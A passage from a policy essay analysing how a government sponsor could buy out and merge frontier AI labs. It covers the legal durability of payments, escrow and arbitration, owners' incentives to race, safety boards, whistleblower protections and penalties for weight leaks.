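This puts a limit on threats. If the sponsor warns A that it will lose its chip supply unless A joins, A's outside option is worth less, so the sponsor can offer less. But the harsher the threat, the more easily A can argue later that the government took its business by force and still owes it the full market price.

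The sponsor would also be safer paying the unconditional 80 in cash. The Supreme Court originally required money. It cast some doubt on that rule in 1974, in a case about the law that created Conrail, but it is still unclear how far a government may pay in shares.

### Binding the next government

A's decision also depends on how likely it thinks a future government is to pay the conditional 40. If it puts the chance at c, joining is worth 80 + 40c, ignoring interest, which reaches 115 only when c is at least 87.5%. B and C would join even if they put the chance at 25%, so the leading lab is the first to stay out as doubt about the government grows.

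Gordon's *Statutory Contracts* describes several ways promised federal money can fail to arrive. Congress usually sets aside funds one year at a time, and the next Congress can stop. Even if it sets aside the whole sum at once, a later president and Congress can together cancel it. A president acting alone can delay payment, as Trump did with security assistance for Ukraine. Businesses respond to this risk. Congress has repeatedly renewed its tax credit for wind power, but developers still rushed to finish projects before each expiry date, and new installations fell by 73% to 93% year over year after past lapses.

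One Congress cannot stop the next from changing the law, but it can make the change expensive. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded investors to take over failing savings banks by letting them count part of the shortfall as capital for as long as 35 years. Congress then changed the capital rules, and regulators seized and closed two of the three banks whose cases later reached the Supreme Court together. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Court held the government liable for damages for breaking its contracts. The banks argued that the government had accepted the risk of such a change and should bear the loss. They did not ask to be exempted from the new law.

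A promise written into a statute can also bind the government. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 promised to cover part of health insurers' losses in new insurance markets, and Congress later withheld the money. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That The Federal Government Must Reimburse Health Insurers* (2020) reports that the court ruled 8–1 that the government still owed them more than $12 billion. According to Morgan Lewis' *High Court Checks Government in Risk Corridors Case* (2020), only a direct repeal would have ended the promise. A hostile Congress could pass such a repeal, so a lab is safer with a signed contract as well as a statute.

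Winning in court takes years, so the sponsor should also make the money hard for the next government to take back. On the day the labs sign, it could deposit the three conditional payments, 120 in total, with a private trustee. The deposit could be in Treasury bonds, since Gordon identifies federal debt as the exception to the rule that spending promises do not last. In 1935 the Supreme Court refused to let Congress rewrite the terms of its own bonds. A later Congress could still pass a law to seize the fund, but contract rights are property under the Takings Clause, so it would probably have to compensate the labs. Escrow requires the government to find 120 at the start instead of spreading the cost over two years. But the government can then safely leave the whole payment until the end, because the labs no longer have to rely on its goodwill.

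Someone also has to decide whether a lab has broken the terms. If the government decides, it can avoid paying by finding a breach. An independent agency could decide instead, but Congress can no longer make an agency independent simply by protecting its members from dismissal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that presidents could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for good cause (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The chief justice's reason was that the commission "unquestionably exercises executive power" (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The Federal Reserve kept its independence (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, 2026), but a merger tribunal has little in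 common with a central bank.

Private arbitrators, chosen jointly by the labs and the sponsor and named in the contract, would be harder for a president to control. The trustee would pay on the due date unless the arbitrators had found a breach or opened a case. The arbitrators would have to finish each case within, say, 90 days, which would protect honest labs from endless investigations but let some hard-to-prove breaches go unpunished. They would also need security clearance to see classified evidence, and the government decides who gets it.

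These protections cover only money. If a later president ordered the merged entity to race, the former owners would still collect their 40. Researchers who had joined because the entity promised to be careful could not sue to enforce that promise.

### Where the terms conflict

Even without domestic competitors, the merged entity's owners have a reason to hurry, because they profit from their shares but bear only part of the harm a dangerous model could do. Suppose waiting six months before a release would cost the entity 30 in profit and prevent expected harm of 50, of which only 10 would fall on the entity. The public would gain from the delay, but the owners would prefer to release immediately.

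The sponsor could cap the payout from the shares at 40. Once the shares reached the cap, owners would gain nothing from extra profit but would still lose if the entity collapsed. The cap would also remove the growth that makes shares attractive, so if A expected uncapped shares to be worth 60, it would want close to 20 in cash to accept the cap.

The sponsor could also take the decision away from owners. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over the training of new models. Development would stop at set checkpoints until the project had made a positive case that continuing was safe, and either technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. The proposal dates from 2025, before the ruling on the Federal Trade Commission. A board that controls a government AI project would very probably exercise executive power, so a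 president could dismiss members who voted to wait. Congress might protect the board better by making the merged entity a publicly supervised private company, but the government would then have less control in an emergency.

Staff who can lose pay for misconduct may not report danger, even if the terms protect criticism. An engineer who helps with a secret training run for a month and then becomes worried might have $2 million in retention pay at stake, and reporting the run means confessing to a breach. The sponsor could promise that the first person to report a run keeps their pay, which would also help it catch owners. But some people will join a forbidden project more readily if they know they can report it later and lose nothing, so the amnesty should exclude whoever organised the run.

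An engineer may also doubt that anyone will act on a report. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a dissent channel that must resolve each complaint, not merely record it, and a representative who argues the case so that the person who raised it can stay anonymous. She would also protect people who reasonably believe that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely, a lower bar than the "substantial and specific danger" in an existing whistleblower law. The lower bar will produce more mistaken reports, and each one that triggers a pause will delay the entity's work.

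Collective penalties, which punish a lab for one employee's leak, could also keep A from joining. Suppose each lab is responsible for leaks by its former staff, 500 of whom can copy the weights, and each of those 500 has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking in any year. Over two years, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. If the penalty for one or more leaks were 40, the lab's expected loss would be about 7. A gains only 5 by joining, so it would refuse.

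The sponsor could charge the lab 10 when an employee acted alone and the lab had followed every security rule, and the full 40 otherwise. A's expected loss would fall to about 2. But managers with an even chance of passing off a release as a leak would then expect to lose 25 by publishing, not 40. Limiting access before closing is a better fix. If only 50 people can copy the weights, the chance of a leak drops to about 2%, and the sponsor can keep the strict rule. Research would slow down, and some of the 450 people who lost access might resign.

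Generous terms also encourage people to found labs in order to sell them, even if the chance of a sale is modest. Suppose a new lab costs 60 to build and would be worth only 40 as a business, so nobody would build it just to run it. If its founders think there is a 25% chance that the sponsor will buy it for 120, as it bought the others, they expect to get 60 on average and break even. Any better chance makes the lab worth building, and each new lab adds another set of weights that someone could publish.

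The sponsor could announce that it will pay later labs their market value and no premium, which would remove the profit from selling to it. However, a lab that receives no premium has nothing to forfeit if it publishes. Investors would not believe an announcement that there will never be a second purchase, since they know the sponsor would want to buy any newcomer with a dangerous model. The sponsor therefore still needs a legal limit on the size of models trained outside the merged entity. The limit would burden start-ups and universities, which would get nothing in return.
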